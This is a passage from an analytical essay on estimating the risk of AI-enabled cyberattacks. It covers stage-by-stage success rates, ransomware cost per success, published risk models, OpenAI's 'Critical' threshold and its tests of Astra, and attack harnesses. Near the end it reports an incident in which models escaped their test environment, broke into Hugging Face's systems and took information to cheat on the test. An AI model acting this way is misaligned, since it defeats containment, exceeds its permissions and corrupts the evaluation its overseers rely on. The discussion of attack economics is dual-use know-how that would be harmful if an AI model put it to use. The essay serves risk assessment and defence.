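Multiplying the three averages gives 0.5%, but the true rate is 1.4%, almost three times as high, because the agent mostly gets into weak companies, where the later stages are also easy. Once inside, it takes control 64% of the time, whereas a test on a random mix of networks would give 40%.

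Dependence can also lower the estimate. An agent on an undefended network may succeed by scanning every machine as fast as it can. A security team might notice these successful runs soonest, so they would be less likely to finish in time than attacks in general.

### Repeated attempts and cost per success

A success rate of 0.15% can still be a threat because the gang can attack many companies. If it attacks 1,000, it can expect one or two ransoms. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 78%, where p is the success rate and n is the number of companies.

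It can also afford the attempts. Trying to break in costs $20 per company, and the attack inside the network costs another $150 at 5% of them. The average is $27.50 per company, or $27,500 for all 1,000. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives about $18,300 per success.

With bought logins, the average cost per company is $2,120 and each success costs about $88,300. Success at any one company is 16 times as likely as when the agent does the break-ins, but it costs nearly five times as much. A gang would therefore buy a login if it wanted to rob one particular company, and let the agent break in if it didn't care which company paid. If the average ransom were $50,000, only letting the agent break in would make money.

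The number of attempts needs as much justification as the success rate. Attacks on different companies are closer to independent than repeated attacks on the same one, but the companies may all run the same software. If the agent relies on one flaw in that software and the maker fixes it, all the remaining attempts fail. The AI company might also close the gang's account after the first few attacks.

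Success rates alone may not show a change in cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Irregular's estimate that GPT-6 Astra's cost per success was roughly a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. How much this helps an attacker depends on the attacker's other costs. If the agent's costs in the example fell to a third, a success would cost about $6,100 for the gang that uses the agent to get in, but still about $85,000 for the gang that buys logins.

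### Published risk models

Few researchers have made such estimates for real AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds limited research on estimating these risks and little guidance on how to present an estimate without settling too early on a simplified score.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, started with a single stage of an attack, the creation of working malware. In its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts used Cybench results to estimate how likely an attacker was to succeed at that stage.

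Murray and colleagues, several of them at SaferAI, built nine models of whole attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack causes. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did.

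They first estimated all these quantities for attackers without useful AI, using past incidents and expert reviews. Experts then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

This method treats a benchmark score as evidence about a stage, not as the stage's probability. That is the right way to use a result obtained with help, but the expert must still judge how much the help mattered, and the estimates show that this is hard. One expert gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult. Another estimated that AI would cut a quantity to a third of its starting value, apparently because the expert overlooked that value.

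In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected yearly damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The reason given was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from the way the estimators reported their uncertainty.

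Those estimators were five different experts played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which supplied all the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. Nine human experts worked only on the remaining one, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them in each of two rounds. In that scenario, which Claude also estimated, the people predicted a much larger increase in total risk than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The risk models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get past an AI company's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and think the numbers are useful for helping experts find exactly where they disagree.

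*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a test result more directly. It estimates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion of additional harm a year if the public had ordinary access to it. For skilled criminal groups, the estimate relies on the model's success rate of about 60% on The Last Ones, a test with a fixed way into the network and no defenders. When the paper multiplies SaferAI's estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack, it gets a success rate of only about 8%.

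The choice between 60% and 8% matters a great deal because additional harm is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, so an inflated success rate inflates the difference by a larger percentage. Even so, the range result can't account for most of the $68 billion, because about 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which less skilled attackers use.

Anterola and colleagues describe their figures as illustrative. Their starting estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, and their model omits correlation between stages and any benefit from defenders' use of AI. They are confident only that public access would cause more than $1 billion of additional harm a year. That benchmark comes from a Californian law, which applies it to a single incident. They apply it to an annual total, so many small frauds could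 exceed it without any one attack being catastrophic.

They also propose a trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. A company would strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate on The Last Ones, with a budget of 100 million tokens, was distinguishable from zero. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this condition, however many runs fail, so the requirement doesn't protect against luck. A cautious company might still want to act on a single success.

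### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

AI companies have to act before these models become precise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, uses thresholds based on what an AI model can do. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

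This definition doesn't include the number of attackers or the damage they would do. As Anterola and colleagues point out, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, so the same model could reach one company's threshold without reaching the other's.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the network access and tools available in higher-risk work, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

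The August decision required much less evidence than the September one. A success with a lot of help may not show that a model has a capability, but it can be enough to stop a company from ruling the capability out.

According to the system card, OpenAI's main tests of whether Astra met the threshold gave it a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the target, research tools and web access. Astra could also use up to 64 copies of itself. The system card states that the supervising experts were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research, which the earlier announcement had left unclear.

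Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

The test environment still supplied the first step of both attacks. The browser attack worked when the browser opened a file, and the operating system attack started from an ordinary user's account. A real attacker would have to get someone to open the file or obtain such an account. Criminals often manage both, so this help lowers the estimated threat less than guidance from a human would have.

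The public evidence is weaker on whether Astra can attack "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes two targets but withholds their names because some users may not have installed fixes yet. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The evidence easily supports OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Astra having reached the level. OpenAI's later conclusion that Astra had reached it requires more extrapolation, although AISI's results on Zero Energy have since given that conclusion some support.

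To design its safeguards, OpenAI also considered specific disasters, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each one, it assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needed. This assessment is closer to the chain method than the threshold is.

### Discount the result, or act early?

One view is that companies and governments should heavily discount a result until evaluators have repeated it without the help. The test environment may have supplied the hardest stages of the attack. GPT-4, for example, could rarely exploit a flaw without being given a description of it. Acting too soon also has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's additional safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend networks.

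The opposing view is that models soon stop needing the help, while protections take time to build. AISI's estimates of progress support this. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the models released that spring exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If a missing stage is four times as long as the longest task a model can complete, closing the gap would take two doublings, which is 16 months at the slower rate and a little over nine at the faster one.

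Some of these delays can be measured directly. The clearest case is Incalmo, the software that turns a model's general instructions into exact commands. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models using Incalmo could complete attacks on nine of ten simulated networks. Without it, they completed none. By January 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete one of these attacks, a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, with only a command line and standard tools.

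| Help removed | Success with it | Success without it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incalmo, in the Equifax simulation | Claude Sonnet 3.5, June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2026 | 7 months |
| Prepared software, in CORE-Bench | GPT-4o, September 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 15 months |
| A planted route, in AISI's ranges | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 8 months |
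| Missing browser defences | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 12 hours |

The first three delays are rough because they run from one publication to the next. AISI's two ranges also differed in other ways. But in these cases the help became unnecessary within about a year, soon enough to matter to a company that needs months to prepare.

The table makes the case for acting early look stronger than it is, because it includes only help that models have stopped needing. Even in the Incalmo tests, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in just two of five trials of the Equifax simulation, and on five of nine networks it couldn't make meaningful progress without the software. There is little sign of improvement at some stages. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored almost the same on avoiding detection. Better models alone may never remove the need for some other kinds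 of help, such as the hardware a large model needs wherever it runs.

Even if a model still needs help to complete an attack, that help may be inexpensive. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tested 18 models on a corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack unaided. When the firm gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, that model matched Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. An attacker with such a harness doesn't have to wait for a better model.

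A single discount for the whole result makes little sense. Evaluators should apply almost no discount for help that the attacker could easily get. For help that models are learning to do without, the company should compare how long models will probably still need it with how long the company needs to prepare. If new safeguards take four months to build and the help may become unnecessary in seven, the company has three months to gather more evidence. A heavy discount is reasonable for help with a stage that the attacker can't buy and on which models aren't improving, as long as evaluators keep testing that stage.

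### What real attackers had to supply

These estimates can be checked against real incidents. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a campaign that used its Claude models. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, and people did not direct the individual steps.

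The attackers therefore supplied the harness themselves. VentureBeat reported that they also needed access to Claude, freely available software for connecting it to other programs, and ordinary security-testing tools. Klein told VentureBeat that any mid-sized criminal group could obtain these resources.

Two months after Anthropic's report, Sonnet 4.5 still needed Incalmo on most of the simulated networks. These attackers didn't need a model that could do everything alone, so anyone who had dismissed every result obtained with a specialised harness would have underestimated them. The chain method avoids this mistake because it counts a harness as available if the attacker can build one.

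An incident disclosed in July 2026 involved much less human help. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's models escaped their isolated environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS reports that they used a previously unknown flaw, gained greater permissions and moved between systems.

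OpenAI supplied the original task, the computing power and a starting position inside its own infrastructure, but the models found their own target and their own way in. The researchers had supplied both of these in Palisade's replication test, so the incident is a reason to raise the estimates for those two stages. It is not evidence that the models could have copied themselves to another company's machines and kept running there, because cheating on the test didn't require that.

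Real incidents can't provide the success rates needed for the chain. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal very little, usually only about attacks that succeeded, and victims can report only the attacks they detect. One real success shows that a stage is possible outside a test, but without knowing how many other attempts failed, an analyst can't tell whether the chance of success was one in two or one in a thousand.
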